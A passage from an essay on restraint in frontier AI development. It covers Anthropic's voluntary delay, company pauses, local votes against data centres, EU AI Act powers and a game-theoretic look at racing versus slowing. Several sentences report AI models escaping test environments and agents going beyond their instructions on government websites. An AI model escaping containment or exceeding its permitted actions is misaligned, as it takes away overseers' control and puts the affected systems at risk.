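All these estimates come from one model that assumes AI research can speed up greatly. If progress depends more on large training runs, a six-week delay could set progress back by closer to six weeks. Much of the delay's purpose is to make the model's weights harder to steal and its behaviour safer, which a count of days doesn't measure. If Anthropic achieves that, it will have steered its own next model, much as the Asilomar scientists adopted precautions before resuming work, though Anthropic, unlike them, acted alone.

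The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks even a joint slowdown on this scale would be too weak, and wants frontier AI development to stop. He had compared Amodei's September proposal to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After the second essay, Häggström (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that slowing to 85 would have been a more accurate comparison.

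OpenAI has also paused training, though only after something went wrong. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported a pause in the summer after a model escaped its test environment. The Korea Herald's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models* (2026) describes another in September, hours after the company disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites. A leading company can evidently pause briefly despite competition, but it has yet to be shown that one would accept a pause long enough to lose its position.

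### Voters and regulators

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten US states decided 41 local measures about data centres, according to a CNBC count cited in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026). They favoured restriction in all but one, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews of industrial projects. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Some of its towns banned data centres outright, and others banned only those that use more than 25 megawatts. One Wisconsin community will now hold a vote on any development costing more than $450 million. Several of the Illinois measures were only advisory.

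*Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) attributes the results to anger over electricity bills and pollution. Most of these voters were not trying to prevent a take-off. They steered where companies can build, but a company that one town rejects can try the next county, as Heathcoat did when he moved to Devon. A statewide pause would be harder to avoid. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that the incoming governors of Georgia and Maine want to pause construction across their states. Georgia is one of the main places where companies are building. If electricity is already the main limit on expansion, enough refusals could slow the growth of computing power, even if voters did not intend that.

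Local votes can also change the terms on which research goes ahead. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, made Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology suspend their riskier recombinant DNA experiments. A board of residents studied the matter for months and recommended allowing the work under slightly stricter rules than the national ones. The city later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology.

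Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Losing a market of about 450 million people would be expensive, so the threat could change how companies test their models everywhere. This power is a stronger means of steering than a voluntary delay because companies do not decide when it applies. But a company could keep a model out of Europe and still use it for research in California, where an intelligence explosion would begin. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, whose agents had broken out of test environments. Some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers such tests, so the investigations may show how far the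 Commission's power extends.

The American government has asked for less. In September, six AI companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

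### Whether competition makes restraint futile

Someone who thinks restraint is futile can accept every past case in which it worked. People gave up Concorde and human cloning because they lost little by doing so, and the Asilomar scientists were delayed by only months. No country has given up a technology that it expected to decide who would be the strongest power while a rival was close behind. A careful company that stops gives its lead to a less careful one, and by Amodei's figures for the American lead, Chinese companies could catch up within 6 to 12 months if all American companies stopped. For this reason, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls a halt "infeasible and undesirable" while arguing for a slower pace. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* likewise proposed limits on superintelligence while giving commercial and national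 reasons to keep competing.

This is a serious argument, but it treats rivals' behaviour as fixed when it depends partly on what they expect. Suppose a company values the outcome at 3 if it and its rival both slow down, 1 if both race, 2 if it races while the rival slows, and 0 if it slows alone. If it thinks the rival will slow with probability p, slowing is worth 3p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, so slowing is better whenever p is above one half. Two such companies may race because each expects the other to, even though both would prefer to slow down together. But if racing while the rival slows is worth 4, racing is better whatever the rival does, and changing expectations will not help.

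Some evidence suggests that people inside the companies have the first set of preferences. In July, 1,386 employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. According to the statement, competitive pressure makes it hard for any company or country to slow down alone. By September, OpenAI was making a similar appeal, as reported in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026). Governments look more like the second case. Trump refused to consider "putting on brakes" because America was "leading China by a lot".

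Belief in a race is therefore one of its causes, as Fisher and Severini argue, though not the only one. Zachary's essay quotes the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, who say that even if technology does not drive history, "the fact that influential people believe that it does has real consequences". The Manhattan Project is the clearest example, because fear of a German bomb kept it going for more than two years after the German army had lost interest in building one. Better information might have eased that fear, although by 1945 the Americans had other reasons to finish.

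Amodei wants a "race to the top", in which Anthropic's safety practices put pressure on other companies to adopt them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence to set this example, which encourages others to do the same.

Lifland would test China's intentions. He wants America to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China's leaders were determined to race, America would resume research as slowly as it could without losing. A joint slowdown would require each country to be able to check that the other was complying. Anthropic now gives outside evaluators access much like an employee's, which could help companies to trust one another. Trump and Xi Jinping have agreed to share information on AI dangers, but that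 falls far short of letting inspectors see what the other country's data centres are training.
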